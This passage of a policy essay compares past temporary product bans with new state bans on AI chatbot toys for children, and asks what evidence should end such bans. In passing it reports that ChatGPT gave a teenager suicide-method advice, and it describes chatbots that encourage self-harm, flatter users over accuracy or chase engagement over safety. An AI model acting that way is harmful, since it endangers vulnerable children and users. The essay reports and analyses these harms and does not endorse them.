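Europeans learned more, and faster, from restricting neonicotinoids, a family of insecticides that farmers often apply to seed. In spring 2012 the European Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to look at new evidence that low doses weaken bees without killing them. EFSA reported in January 2013. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 485/2013* then restricted three of the insecticides on crops that attract bees and banned the sale of treated seed for those crops from 1 December 2013. The restrictions had no end date, but the Commission committed to start reviewing new evidence within two years.

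The largest field trial in the sources from this period took place in northern Germany in spring 2014. Researchers compared two landscapes of 65 square kilometres, one where farmers had sown oilseed rape treated with the neonicotinoid clothianidin and one where they had sown it without. *Large-scale monitoring of effects of clothianidin-dressed OSR seeds on pollinating insects* (Sterk, Peters and colleagues, 2016) describes a test with ten bumblebee hives at each of six places in each landscape. *Large-scale monitoring of effects of clothianidin-dressed oilseed rape seeds on pollinating insects* (Peters, Gao and Zumkier, 2016) describes a similar test with mason bees, with 1,500 cocoons at each site. Neither team found that the treated crop harmed the bees' growth or breeding.

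This test was realistic, but it used only one landscape of each kind, so a difference in weather or wild flowers could have hidden an effect or created one. Farmers sow winter rape in late summer, so the treated seed presumably went into the ground just before the ban on it began. Repeating the trial later would have required a special permit.

*Impacts of neonicotinoid use on long-term population changes in wild bees* (Woodcock, Isaac and colleagues, 2016) compared 18 years of English records of 62 wild bee species with where farmers had grown treated oilseed rape. Species disappeared more often where farmers had grown more of it, and the link was three times as strong for species that feed on the crop. According to *An update of the Worldwide Integrated Assessment (WIA) on systemic insecticides*, scientists had known nothing about the effect on whole populations of wild bees until this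 study. The records ended in 2011, before the restrictions, so this was again research on past use. A link of this kind can't prove cause, but no trial with hives could have covered so many species for so long.

When the British government voted against the restrictions, it cited one of its own field studies, which had reported no clear link between neonicotinoid insecticides and the health of bumblebee colonies. In *Neonicotinoids impact bumblebee colony fitness in the field*, Goulson (2015) reanalysed that study's data, without collecting any more, and found that colonies with more neonicotinoids in their food grew less and produced fewer queens.

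In February 2018, after a systematic search of evidence published since 2013, EFSA's *Neonicotinoids* concluded that most uses posed a risk to wild bees and honeybees. In May the Commission restricted the three insecticides to permanent greenhouses. The earlier restrictions had given researchers time, and EFSA had the staff to collect and assess their findings, a job that neither toy law assigns to anyone.

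The restrictions also led many growers of oilseed rape to spray pyrethroids, an older family of insecticides that can kill bees too. Regulators who measured only the harm from neonicotinoids therefore couldn't know how much the restrictions had helped bees. The same problem arises with toys, because a child without a chatbot bear may do very different things instead, such as talk to her brother, watch television or borrow a phone that runs the same model.

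### What a laboratory can find out about AI toys

Gans expects laboratory results to hold in the real world when what is being tested works the same way there, but warns that they are less reliable when people change their behaviour in response to it. AI toys raise questions of both kinds.

| Question about the toy | What it takes to answer |
|---|---|
| Does it give dangerous or sexual answers? | Thousands of scripted conversations |
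| Do children think it is alive, or trust it too much? | An afternoon each with some dozens of children |
| Does it slow speech or crowd out other play? | A few hundred families for about a year |
| Does it lead a few children into danger? | Very many users, or the makers' records of conversations |

Only the last question requires something close to a mass market. Researchers can study the first without involving children, and without a toy if the model company gives them access to the model with the toymaker's settings, so a ban hardly hinders them. Their results may soon be out of date, though, because a toy in 2031 will probably not use a model tested in 2027.

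Laboratory tests can also miss a harm because nobody looks for it. According to *Neonicotinoid seed treatment on sugar beet in England*, regulators judged insecticides by whether they killed insects other than their targets. Laboratory studies found little sign that neonicotinoids killed bees directly, but did find smaller colonies, fewer queens and changes in how bees foraged. Testing an AI product for forbidden answers would likewise have missed most of the problems the Cambridge researchers saw.

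### What takes months at home

Only research in homes can show whether a child loses interest in an AI teddy bear after three weeks or still talks to it every night after ten months, and whether that time replaces television or conversation with her parents.

A few hundred families could be enough to test whether a chatbot toy harms children's vocabulary. Suppose researchers randomly give half the families a chatbot bear and the other half an otherwise identical bear that plays recorded stories, then test the children's vocabulary after a year. By a common rule of thumb, each group needs about 16 ÷ *d*² children, where *d* is the smallest difference worth finding, measured in standard deviations. For a difference of 0.3, which would move a typical child from the middle of her age group to about the 38th percentile, that is 178 children per group. If a fifth of the families drop out, the researchers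 would need to recruit about 450 in all. For a difference of 0.1, they would need about 1,600 children per group before allowing for dropouts.

The breast implant studies show why those dropouts are a problem. A study of 450 families that keeps 90% of them would be far more useful than one of 80,000 that keeps 20%. The researchers most need to hear from families who give up on the bear because it upsets their child.

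An ethics board might object to giving children a toy whose sale a state has banned to protect them. The researchers could answer that families in most states can buy it anyway, and that they would monitor the children more closely than shops do. The objection gets stronger as evidence of harm grows, so the best time for such a trial is early, while it is still unclear whether the toy is harmful. Since neither law exempts research, the trial would be legally safest in a state without a ban.

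Rare dangers are harder to detect. If one child in 50,000 acts on a toy's advice and gets hurt, a trial of this size will not find it, and parents may not connect the accident with the toy. But AI toys are easier to monitor than implants or insecticides, because the conversations pass through a company's server. Under strict privacy rules, a regulator could search a sample of these conversations for dangerous advice before anyone was hurt. Children would still have to be using the toys, but this could reveal dangers with far fewer injuries than waiting for hospital reports.

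### Comparing states with and without a ban

The toys remain on sale in most of the country, so the bans in California and New York don't stop Americans from learning about harm through use. California can learn from sales in Texas while its own children wait. It can therefore get the value of 7 that the worked example gives for waiting, even if use is the only way to learn about harm, provided that somebody in Texas measures the toys' effects. This arrangement leaves children in other states to bear the risk, and it would end if Congress passed a national ban such as Representative Moore's.

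Comparing children in states with and without a ban would probably not show whether the toys cause harm. Suppose that the toys lower a child's vocabulary score by 0.3 standard deviations, and that 5% of children in Texas own one and none in California do. The average score in Texas would fall by only 0.015 standard deviations. By the same rule of thumb, researchers would need about 71,000 children in each state to detect that, and differences in preschools, income and languages spoken at home would easily obscure it. If half of all Texan children owned one, about 700 children in each state would be statistically enough, but the other differences would remain.

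Researchers could partly account for those other differences by comparing how each state's average changes after the bans begin. They would need measurements from before the bans start in early 2027, and neither law funds them.

Researchers can compare owners with non-owners without waiting for the toys to become common, but parents who buy chatbot bears are not a random sample. They may be richer, busier or keener on technology than other parents, and any of these differences could affect how a child learns to talk. The English bee study had a similar weakness, but it could at least use records from before farmers sowed treated seed. A randomised trial is the surest way to avoid this bias.

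### What would settle the question

A trial like the one above could provide much of the information legislators need if the researchers added two steps. They would observe every child with the bear in a short laboratory session before sending the bears home, then check a year later whether the children who clung to the bear in the session were the ones who fell behind. If so, short tests can predict harm that develops slowly, and later toys could be judged without selling them first. If the session predicts nothing, Hinduja is right that people can learn about harm only when the toys are used, and researchers would learn very little about development during a ban without home trials.

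After the year, they would switch off the chatbots and test the children again six months later. If those who had fallen behind catch up, the harm is largely reversible, and the case for allowing sales while monitoring closely for harm becomes much stronger. If they don't, using even one year of open sales to learn about the harm could do lasting damage to children.

Someone could check fairly easily whether the bans themselves help by counting new studies, since researchers usually register trials before they begin. If many more home studies of AI toys start in 2027 and 2028 than in the two years before, and their funders or authors cite the bans as the reason, the bans will have helped. A legislature could also fund such studies, as Switzerland funded a research programme on genetically modified crops during its moratorium.

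When a trial starts matters as much as its funding. A trial that recruits families in 2027 could report by the end of 2029, a year before California's ban expires. The first core study of breast implants began six years after the FDA restricted them. With the same delay, a trial of the toys would recruit its first family in 2033, two years after the toys returned to Californian shops.

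## How earlier temporary bans ended

A trial of AI toys with results due in 2029 will matter only if somebody acts on those results. When governments have temporarily banned products before, good evidence has sometimes arrived in time but had no effect.

Five cases show how differently such bans can end: phthalates (chemicals that soften plastic) in American toys, the heart surgery drug aprotinin in the European Union, genetically modified (GM) crops in Switzerland, a GM aubergine in India, and facial recognition for American police. Few are sales moratoriums in the strict sense. Switzerland and India banned growing the crops, European regulators suspended aprotinin's licences, and some of the facial recognition halts were companies' own decisions to stop selling. But in each case someone stopped a product and later had to decide whether to allow it again.

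| Ban | What was to end it | Who had to supply the evidence | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three phthalates in toys, US, 2009 | A final rule from the safety agency, based on an expert panel's report | The panel | About two years for the panel, then 180 days for the rule | Panel reported in 2014. The 2017 rule kept one ban, lifted two and added four substances |
| Aprotinin, EU, 2008 | Finding patients for whom the benefits clearly outweigh the risks | The makers | None | Suspension lifted in 2013 for a narrower group. Back on sale in 2016 |
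| Growing GM crops, Switzerland, 2005 | A fixed date | A national research programme, though nothing tied the ban to its results | November 2010 | Reassuring results in 2012. Ban now runs to the end of 2030 |
| Bt brinjal, India, 2010 | Independent studies that satisfy the public and professionals | Nobody in particular | None | Still in force in 2025 |
| Facial recognition for police, Amazon and Microsoft, 2020 | Amazon: one year. Microsoft: a national law | Nobody | Amazon: June 2021. Microsoft: none | Amazon extended its halt indefinitely. Congress passed no such law |
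| Facial recognition for local police, Virginia, 2021 | A new state law | Nobody | None | A 2022 law allowed systems that pass an accuracy test |

A temporary ban ended because of evidence if different findings would have changed the outcome. Nobody can test this directly, but the American law on phthalates probably comes closest to such a test.

### Phthalates in toys

The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act became law on 14 August 2008. Section 108, codified as *Prohibition on sale of certain products containing specified phthalates*, permanently banned three phthalates in toys and child care articles at concentrations above 0.1%. It provisionally banned three others, DINP, DIDP and DnOP, in child care articles and only those toys that a child can put in her mouth. Both bans began in February 2009.

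The provisional ban had no end date. It was to last until the CPSC issued a final rule, and the law set out the steps:

1. The CPSC appoints a panel of experts.
2. The panel has 18 months to examine every phthalate used in children's products, along with the substances that makers use instead.
3. It then has 180 days to report and to recommend any further bans.
4. The CPSC has another 180 days to issue its rule. It must decide whether to continue the provisional ban "to ensure a reasonable certainty of no harm" to children, pregnant women and other susceptible people, with an adequate margin of safety. It must also ban other phthalates in children's products where this is necessary to protect children's health.

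Congress told the panel to start afresh, reviewing earlier work without treating it as decisive. That work included a 2001 conclusion by another CPSC panel that DINP posed little risk to most children. The new panel also had to consider phthalates in combination, including those that people absorb from other sources, such as cosmetics.

Because of that last instruction, the panel recommended a permanent ban on DINP. It found that some phthalates, including DINP, harm the developing male reproductive tract, and that their effects add up. Toxicologists can estimate the combined effect by dividing each dose by the dose they consider safe and adding the fractions. If a pregnant woman takes in 60% of the safe dose of one phthalate, 30% of another and 20% of DINP, no single dose would be a worry, but together they come to 110%. DIDP and DnOP do not affect male development in this way, and the panel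 found that neither was a risk on its own. In a summary that the CPSC published, it advised lifting the ban on both. It also recommended a new provisional ban on another substance, DIOP, until more data were available.

The panel reported about two years late. It first met in April 2010, so its report was due in about April 2012, but the CPSC dates the final report to 18 July 2014. The law also allowed a slow start, because it set an earliest date for the CPSC to begin appointing the panel but no deadline.

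The CPSC then took even longer to issue its rule, which was due in January 2015. According to CPSC's *Prohibition of Children's Toys and Child Care Articles Containing Specified Phthalates* (2017), the agency published a proposal on 30 December 2014 and the final rule on 27 October 2017, nearly three years after the deadline.

During those years the two sides argued about data. The panel had relied on a national health survey from 2005 and 2006, partly because it included unusually many pregnant women. EMBSI (2014), ExxonMobil's biomedical research company, objected that the panel had used outdated or wrong data. It calculated that, with these errors corrected, the combined risk was below the level of concern, which would leave no scientific basis for restricting DINP. ExxonMobil made DINP, so it had an interest in the outcome, but the objection was reasonable. If people's exposure to the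 other phthalates falls, their total exposure falls too, and they can be exposed to more DINP before the combined risk becomes a concern. CPSC staff analyzed four newer rounds of the survey and twice asked for public comments on the results. The commissioners then adopted a rule substantially the same as their proposal.

The rule made the ban on DINP permanent and extended it to all toys, including those too big to put in the mouth. It added four phthalates that the panel had linked to effects on male development, but left out DIOP. It ended the bans on DIDP and DnOP. The commissioners approved the rule 3–2 along party lines, according to The Toy Association's *CPSC Approves Final Phthalates Rule* (2017), so the written test and long scientific report evidently did not keep politics out of the decision. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency had not given the public a proper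 chance to comment and had not considered what the ban on DINP would cost, but it left the rule in force.

I think this still counts as an ending based on evidence, mainly because the three substances had different outcomes. Congress had put them under the same ban on the same day, and the same panel and agency considered all three. If the commissioners had simply favored or opposed bans, they would have treated all three the same way.

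The provisional ban continued by default until there was a rule, so the delays kept all three substances out of toys. If Congress had given the ban a five-year sunset clause like New York's, it would have lapsed in February 2014, five months before the panel advised banning DINP permanently. But the delays also kept DIDP and DnOP illegal for more than three years after the panel had cleared them. The European Union's 1999 emergency ban on the same six phthalates lasted only three months at a time, and officials renewed it about twenty times before a permanent law replaced it in 2005.

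The New York State Senate text takes its definition of a children's toy from section 108, so New York's legislators knew of that section. They did not copy its panel, deadlines or test. Copying those would have been harder, since New York has no equivalent of the CPSC, and the CPSC's acting chairman says the agency cannot evaluate psychological harm.

### Aprotinin

Surgeons gave patients aprotinin to reduce bleeding during heart bypass operations. In 2007 a Canadian trial called BART, which compared it with two other drugs, stopped early because more of the patients on aprotinin had died. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Aprotinin*, Germany suspended the drug on 5 November 2007, its maker Bayer then withdrew it worldwide, and the European Commission made the suspension binding across the EU on 15 February 2008.

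For the suspension to be lifted, the makers had to identify a group of patients for whom aprotinin's benefits clearly outweighed its risks, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Antifibrinolytics containing aprotinin, aminocaproic acid and tranexamic acid* (2013). They had no deadline, but the agency's committee on medicines planned to review the drug again when the BART trial's final results came out. Germany requested that review in March 2010.

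The committee changed its mind mostly because of a reanalysis of the old trial. It showed that 5.8% of patients on aprotinin had died within 30 days, compared with 4.2% and 3.9% on the other two drugs. With about 800 patients in each group, chance could explain the difference. The results were compatible with anything from 10% fewer deaths on aprotinin than on the drug with the 4.2% death rate to about twice as many.

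The reanalysis also revealed faults in the trial. The researchers had left some patients out of the results without explanation. Patients on aprotinin had also received less heparin, which stops blood from clotting in the heart-lung machine. Aprotinin lengthens some measures of clotting time, so doctors who used an unsuitable test may have thought their patients had enough heparin when they didn't. Clots could then have caused some of the deaths.

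In February 2012 the European Medicines Agency recommended lifting the suspension of aprotinin, but only for adults at high risk of major blood loss who were having bypass surgery and no other heart operation. Canada had already lifted its suspension in 2011, according to *Aprotinin in high-risk isolated coronary artery bypass graft patients*. The European Commission did not issue its decision until 18 September 2013, according to the agency's *Antifibrinolytic medicines*.

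Ten committee members dissented. They did not think the heparin explanation fitted the deaths at every hospital in the trial, and they worried that the drug had reduced severe bleeding but not deaths. They thought the suspension should stay until there was clear evidence that aprotinin did not raise mortality, which only a large new trial could provide. The company considered such a trial unfeasible, so the dissenters' standard would in practice have made the ban permanent. The majority applied the exit criterion, which was whether the benefits outweighed the risks for some group of patients.

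Aprotinin returned in February 2016 with a compulsory registry, and only hospitals that agreed to take part could buy it. Colson, Gaudriot and colleagues (2025) report in *Half-Dose versus Full Dose of Aprotinin in Cardiac Surgery* that the registry covered 6,798 patients at 83 centres. A safety study published in 2022 found no warning signs. But only about 23% of the patients had the operation for which regulators had approved the drug. The rest had other operations, where the committee had thought its safety was not well enough understood.

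The registry also recorded only patients who received aprotinin, so it could not show whether they would have done better on another drug. An analysis of earlier studies, *Aprotinin May Increase Mortality in Low and Intermediate Risk*, suggested that aprotinin might raise mortality in lower-risk patients, including many who have only a bypass, but might be justified in high-risk patients. If that is right, the agency let the drug back partly for the wrong patients. The agency had evidence for ending the ban, but that evidence did not answer the original question, and Colson and colleagues were still asking for a large randomised trial in 2025.

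### Switzerland's moratorium on GM crops

Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing GM crops on 27 November 2005. The next month the government started a national research programme on the benefits and risks of GM plants. Scientists could still sow GM seed for research under strict controls, an exemption that both toy laws lack. Even with this exemption, activists wrecked part of a wheat trial near Zurich in 2008.

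In *GMO-free agriculture* (2009), the Swiss Federal Council proposed extending the ban on GMOs in agriculture by three years, because it would otherwise end before the research programme finished and officials could act on the results. All the cantons supported the extension, as did the farmers' and consumers' organisations. Researchers were among the opponents, although the ban was supposed to give them time.

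The programme's scientists reported in 2012 that they had found no harm to health or the environment from the GM plants they studied, and only modest benefits for Swiss farmers. Within a year Parliament extended the ban again, to the end of 2017. By December 2015 the government was planning another extension, to 2021. *Legal bases and requirements*, a chronology from the Swiss environment office (FOEN), gives different reasons for this one: the government now wanted time to protect farms that grow no GM crops and to preserve consumers' freedom of choice.

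Parliament kept extending the ban by large majorities. In 2021 the lower house voted 144 to 27 to continue it to the end of 2025, according to AgroPages' *National Council must report on coexistence and liability*. Members also rejected proposals to exempt gene editing, which can change a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. In 2025 the Senate approved the latest extension with no votes against, Swissinfo reported. The ban was originally set for five years but will have lasted 25 by the end of 2030, the current end date given in SECB's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, a page from the government's expert committee on biosafety.

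The research programme studied whether GM crops were dangerous and whether they would be profitable, but many voters cared about other things, so it would be unfair to say the Swiss ignored the science. The programme also found only modest benefits, so Switzerland gave up little by keeping the ban. Consumers lose little too, because Swiss companies can import food and animal feed made from approved GM plants.

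The latest delays concern the rules for gene-edited plants. In 2022 Parliament asked the government for a bill by the middle of 2024, but by that autumn the government was planning to present one in early 2026, according to Swissinfo. The European Union adopted its own law in June 2026. Bruno Studer, a plant breeder who wants Switzerland to follow the EU, writes in ETH Zurich's *Bruno Studer, when will we see drought-tolerant CRISPR crops in Swiss fields?* (2026) that the debate has moved from health and environmental risks to patents, market concentration and consumer choice; safety trials could not settle these newer issues.

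The Swiss ban on GM crops should worry both sponsors of the toy bans. Gounardes wants time for research, but the Swiss extended their ban even after the research was done. Padilla wants time to develop better rules, which the Swiss still don't have. The case also suggests that a sunset clause is a weaker protection against a permanent ban than it seems, at least when the product is unpopular. If American parents come to dislike AI toys as much as Swiss farmers and consumers dislike GM crops, the bans will be easy to renew whatever the studies find.

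### India's Bt brinjal

Bt brinjal is an aubergine, known in India as brinjal, with a gene from a soil bacterium that makes the plant produce a protein that kills its worst insect pest. India's regulatory committee cleared it for cultivation in October 2009. The environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, then held public meetings in seven cities and imposed a moratorium on 9 February 2010.

Ramesh's moratorium had no end date. It would last until independent studies established the crop's long-term safety for health and the environment "to the satisfaction of both the public and professionals". He did not specify how many professionals had to be satisfied or how anyone would measure the public's opinion. No institution had to carry out the studies by a certain date or announce that the condition had been met.

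Scientists soon tried once to meet it. In September 2010 six Indian academies of science and engineering reported that the crop was safe enough for limited release. The report turned out to contain passages copied from an article by a scientist who supported GM crops, and Ramesh dismissed it. If the ban had named a judge and listed the required studies, a better report could have replaced this one. Instead, the episode mostly gave each side another reason to distrust the other.

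Neighbouring Bangladesh approved Bt brinjal in 2013, and farmers there started growing it the next year. A randomised trial among them found substantially higher yields and lower spending on pesticides. This is good evidence that the crop works, but the moratorium depended on long-term safety, which a season or two of harvests can't establish. In 2020 Indian regulators allowed field trials of two other Bt brinjal varieties if state governments consented. The moratorium was still in force in 2025, fifteen years after it began.

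The Future of Life Institute's proposed ban on superintelligence would last until there is scientific consensus and public support, nearly the same two conditions as in the Indian case. Its supporters may be content with a ban that never ends, but that case is discouraging for anyone who wants the conditions to be met.

### Facial recognition

In June 2020, during protests over a police officer's killing of George Floyd, three large companies changed their policies on facial recognition within four days. IBM announced it would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon put a one-year ban on police use of its product, Rekognition, and hoped Congress would use the time to pass rules. Microsoft refused to sell the technology to American police departments until there was a national law grounded in human rights.

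IBM was leaving the market, so it didn't need a plan for resuming sales. Amazon and Microsoft were waiting for Congress to regulate police use of facial recognition. Congress passed no such law, and in May 2021 Amazon extended its halt until further notice. Police could keep buying from specialist companies such as Clearview AI, which had made no similar promise, so the halts put little pressure on legislators.

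The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory, regularly tests facial recognition programs that developers submit. In 2019 it reported that many of them wrongly matched Black and Asian faces far more often than white ones. Amazon or Microsoft could have promised to resume sales once its product showed similar error rates for every group in a NIST test. Neither did, perhaps because the public also objected to what police might do with a system that worked well.

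From July 2021 Virginia barred local police from buying or using facial recognition unless the legislature specifically authorised it. A year later a new law let them use it, but only with programs that have achieved at least 98% true positives in a relevant NIST test, with "minimal performance variations" across race, skin tone, ethnicity and gender. Police may not use a match as grounds for an arrest warrant.

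A number was better than "satisfaction" because a company can check whether it has met it. But a 98% true positive rate means only that the program finds 98 of every 100 people who are in the database. The law sets no limit on false matches, which get innocent people arrested. If a program wrongly flags one face in 100,000, a search through a million photographs produces about ten innocent suspects.

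New evidence probably didn't end Virginia's ban either. The best programs had already scored above 98% in NIST tests when the ban began, and police had lobbied to get the technology back. The legislature seems to have decided to allow facial recognition and then used the tests to limit which programs police could buy. That is a reasonable use of a test, but it means the ban could have ended the same way without any new findings.

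### What the endings based on evidence had in common

By the strict standard, only phthalates and aprotinin count. In both cases, an official body had to review the evidence and decide a written question that was narrow enough for research to inform. Neither ban could lapse during the review. The reviewers could also lift a ban in part. The CPSC lifted the ban on two phthalates and kept it on the third, and the European committee allowed aprotinin again for some patients.

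Deadlines seem to have mattered less. Officials missed the several deadlines in the phthalates law by years, while the aprotinin suspension ended sooner even though the drug's makers had no deadline. New experiments were not essential either, since both decisions rested largely on reviews of existing studies. Switzerland paid for a research programme, but its Parliament had no duty to respond to the results.

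A rival explanation is that specialist agencies decided about phthalates and aprotinin, while voters, ministers, legislators or companies decided the rest. Agencies may follow evidence more closely whatever the law requires of them. People also tend to give agencies technical questions and keep questions about values for themselves. If so, a legislature that added an exit criterion to a toy ban but kept the decision for itself might gain very little. The restrictions on breast implants and neonicotinoids don't help distinguish the two explanations, because agencies were in charge of those too.

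Five cases are far too few to show which features of a ban affect how it ends. If two of the five bans share a feature that has nothing to do with how bans end, there is a one-in-ten chance that they are the two that ended on evidence. Anyone who compares the cases looks at many features, and with seven such irrelevant features, there is a better than even chance that at least one fits perfectly.

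These cases are also famous, partly because people fought over them for years, so they are not a random sample. A ban that quietly expired after three years would leave much less of a record, and none of the five laws expired on schedule. Both toy bans will do so if legislators do nothing, so the cases are least informative about the most likely ending.

### Counting more bans

Researchers could do much better by listing every temporary product ban that a set of legislatures and agencies adopted over, say, thirty years. Before looking up how each ban ended, they would record whether it had an exit criterion, a named judge and a research budget. If 60% of bans with a criterion ended because of evidence and 30% of those without one did, about 40 bans of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. They would need to compare agencies with agencies and legislatures with legislatures,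 because agencies might both write more criteria and end more of their bans because of evidence, even if the criteria don't help.

Deciding which bans ended because of evidence would be hard, because politicians who have already made up their minds can usually find a study to cite. For the toy bans, somebody could still avoid this problem by asking legislators in California and New York, before any large study is published, which findings would make them renew the ban and which would make them let it lapse. Their answers could then be compared with their votes in 2030 and 2031.

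## What evidence should be needed to impose or lift a ban

Legislators have to decide how much proof is enough and who must supply it before they can say which findings would change their votes. Neither of the toy laws contains an evidence standard, but two other bodies of law have one for temporary bans. World trade law sets conditions for restricting a food or crop before anyone can tell whether it is dangerous, and European financial law sets conditions for stopping the sale of an investment to the public.

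### Provisional measures in trade law

WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement)* (1994) is the World Trade Organization's treaty on food safety and on animal and plant health. It generally requires governments to base such measures on a risk assessment. Article 5.7 lets a government act without one if it meets four requirements:

1. The scientific evidence is insufficient. WTO judges take this to mean that nobody could do an adequate risk assessment with it, so ordinary scientific doubt doesn't count. They have also accepted that new findings can make evidence insufficient again.
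2. The measure rests on whatever pertinent information exists, such as the work of international organisations or other governments' measures.
3. The government seeks the further information it needs for a more objective assessment.
4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

The treaty doesn't cover what toys say, so California and New York can ignore it, but it is a useful test of their laws. Nobody can yet assess how a year with a chatbot bear affects a three-year-old's speech, so the evidence on that harm is insufficient. It is much less clear that the evidence on dangerous answers is insufficient, because tests like PIRG's can measure those. The available information is thin but pertinent. Both laws fail the last two requirements, because neither orders any research and a sunset clause ends a ban without requiring anyone to review the evidence.

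*Provisional measures under Article 5.7 of the WTO's Agreement* (Lang, 2008) considers a government that has good grounds for a provisional measure but refuses to do the research. If the government must meet all four requirements, it loses the exception and needs a risk assessment, which it can't produce without the research. It would then have to lift the measure, even though the people the measure protects might be in as much danger as before. But if refusing had no consequence, a government could keep a "provisional" ban forever by never doing the research.

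The best-known dispute about waiting in this area of law is over GM crops. The European Union stopped approving new ones in October 1998, and the United States, Canada and Argentina complained in 2003. InforMEA's *European Communities — Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (2006) summarises the WTO panel's ruling that five member states, the European Commission or both had kept applications from reaching a final decision, though no law required this. The panel found that the halt affected every application pending in August 2003.

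The WTO panel treated Europe's halt on GM crop approvals as a decision to postpone decisions rather than a health measure, so it didn't ask whether science justified the halt. Howse and Horn (2009) explain in *European Communities* that the main complaint concerned regulators' duty to decide "without undue delay". The panel upheld that complaint for most of the crops in dispute, but did not rule on whether GM crops are safe.

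Several member states had also banned crops that the EU had approved. The panel did examine the evidence for these bans, and found that none was based on a proper risk assessment. The record also did not show that there was too little evidence to make one. The governments therefore couldn't rely on Article 5.7, and the panel presumed that they were keeping their bans without sufficient scientific evidence (WTO, 2006).

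Under this approach, a government may keep a temporary ban in place while it investigates an unknown risk, but only until the risk can be assessed. The treaty still lets each government choose how much risk its people should bear, a right that UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, includes in its training course on the agreement. A legislature can use good evidence to learn how often a toy bear gives dangerous answers, but it has to decide what rate is acceptable.

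Enforcement is weaker than the text suggests. EEAS's *EU statements as delivered at the regular DSB meeting* (2026) shows that the GM case was still on the WTO's agenda in April 2026, and that the EU was filing status reports nearly twenty years after it lost.

### The European ban on binary options

A binary option is a bet on a price. The customer receives a fixed sum if, say, the euro is above a certain level at noon, and otherwise usually loses the stake. In 2018 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, banned firms from marketing or selling these bets to ordinary customers. The ban began on 2 July for an initial three months, according to the December 2018 renewal decision.

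ESMA had to meet three main conditions before it could act. There had to be a significant concern about investor protection or a threat to the markets. The problem had to be one that neither existing EU rules nor national regulators had solved. ESMA also had to check that the ban wouldn't do disproportionate harm to investors or markets.

The evidence against binary options was unusually good. National regulators had found that ordinary customers consistently lost money on them. The same investigation found that 74–89% of retail accounts typically lost money on contracts for difference, a related kind of bet that ESMA restricted at the same time. Simple arithmetic shows why most binary options customers lose. Suppose a €100 bet earns €80 if the customer is right and loses the €100 if not. A customer who is right half the time loses €10 a bet on average, and after 100 bets only about 14% of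 such customers will be ahead.

ESMA had to review the ban at least every three months, and the ban would expire unless ESMA renewed it (JD Supra, *EU ban relating to binary options*, 2018). According to the renewal decision, ESMA "did not obtain evidence contradicting its overall finding" at the September review, and the existing rules had not changed. It renewed the ban but exempted options on which a customer could not lose money, and some longer-term options with an approved prospectus that left the seller with no stake in the result (ESMA, 2018). The ban therefore became more precise within three months, while the toy laws will cover the same products until they expire, unless a legislature amends them.

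ESMA let its ban lapse in July 2019, after most national regulators had adopted permanent bans that were at least as strict. A temporary ban with good evidence and regular reviews can therefore end in a permanent one, which is reasonable if the product is likely to leave buyers worse off.

Copying the three-month renewal cycle for toys would be a mistake, because a useful study of children takes more than a year. Treating a lack of contrary evidence as a reason to renew a ban also has a weakness, because ordinary customers who can't buy a product can't produce new records showing that they do well with it. This matters a lot for a toy whose effects nobody has measured, though it hardly mattered for binary options, where customers' expected returns were so poor.

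### The burden of proof in AB 1064

ESMA had to justify its own ban. AB 1064, a California bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, put the burden on companies instead. The final version, in CalMatters' *AB 1064* (2025), barred them from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable of any of the following":

- encouraging the child towards self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drugs, alcohol or disordered eating;
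- offering therapy without a professional's direct supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help;
- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law;
- engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions;
- putting agreement with the user ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety;
- putting engagement, meaning keeping the user talking, ahead of these safeguards.

The attorney general could have sought $25,000 per violation, and a child who suffered actual harm could have sued.

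Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. In his veto message, reprinted in California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), he warned that it "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products and argued that adolescents need to learn to use AI safely. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), the bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, blamed the veto on lobbying by technology companies. According to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), it was unclear what changes would have satisfied Newsom.

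Probably no chatbot built on a large language model could meet the condition if it is read literally. A chatbot is capable of anything it might do even once, and no finite number of tests can show that it will never do a particular thing. A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, added that some items depend on facts the chatbot doesn't have. Ordinary weight-loss tips could encourage an eating disorder that a child hasn't mentioned. The coalition also gave the example of a seven-year-old who asks about Santa. A chatbot that plays along arguably puts her belief ahead of factual accuracy.

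A court might have read "foreseeably" to cover only failures that a careful company would expect. Even then, a company could hardly have called a safeguard failure in a long conversation unforeseeable, because the bill's findings stated that safeguards work less well in long conversations and that companies had confirmed this. Systems like Hello Barbie, which chose from replies that people had written, would have been the most likely to meet the condition, but they aren't generative AI, so it didn't apply to them.

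Still, Newsom's fear of a total ban was probably exaggerated. The bill covered only chatbots that remembered earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, asked unprompted questions about emotions, and kept up a dialogue about personal matters. A company could have kept serving minors by dropping any one of these three features for them. The law that followed the veto suggests that this is practical, because it makes companies switch off a chatbot's memory of past conversations for children unless a parent changes the setting.

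That law is SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on the same day as the toy ban. According to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026), it is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him advice on methods, and even OpenAI supported it. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) lists fourteen things a chatbot should not do with a child, such as claiming to feel emotion or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, but companies need only take "reasonable measures" to prevent them. An earlier version would also have required companies to ensure that a chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" of certain harms, but the final digest no longer includes this duty (CalMatters, 2026).

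California thus replaced a standard that nobody could meet with one that a company can meet even if its product fails. For example, a company could take every reasonable measure and still sell a toy bear that gives a dangerous answer in one conversation in 500. A maximum failure rate avoids both problems because companies can meet it and outsiders can check whether they have.

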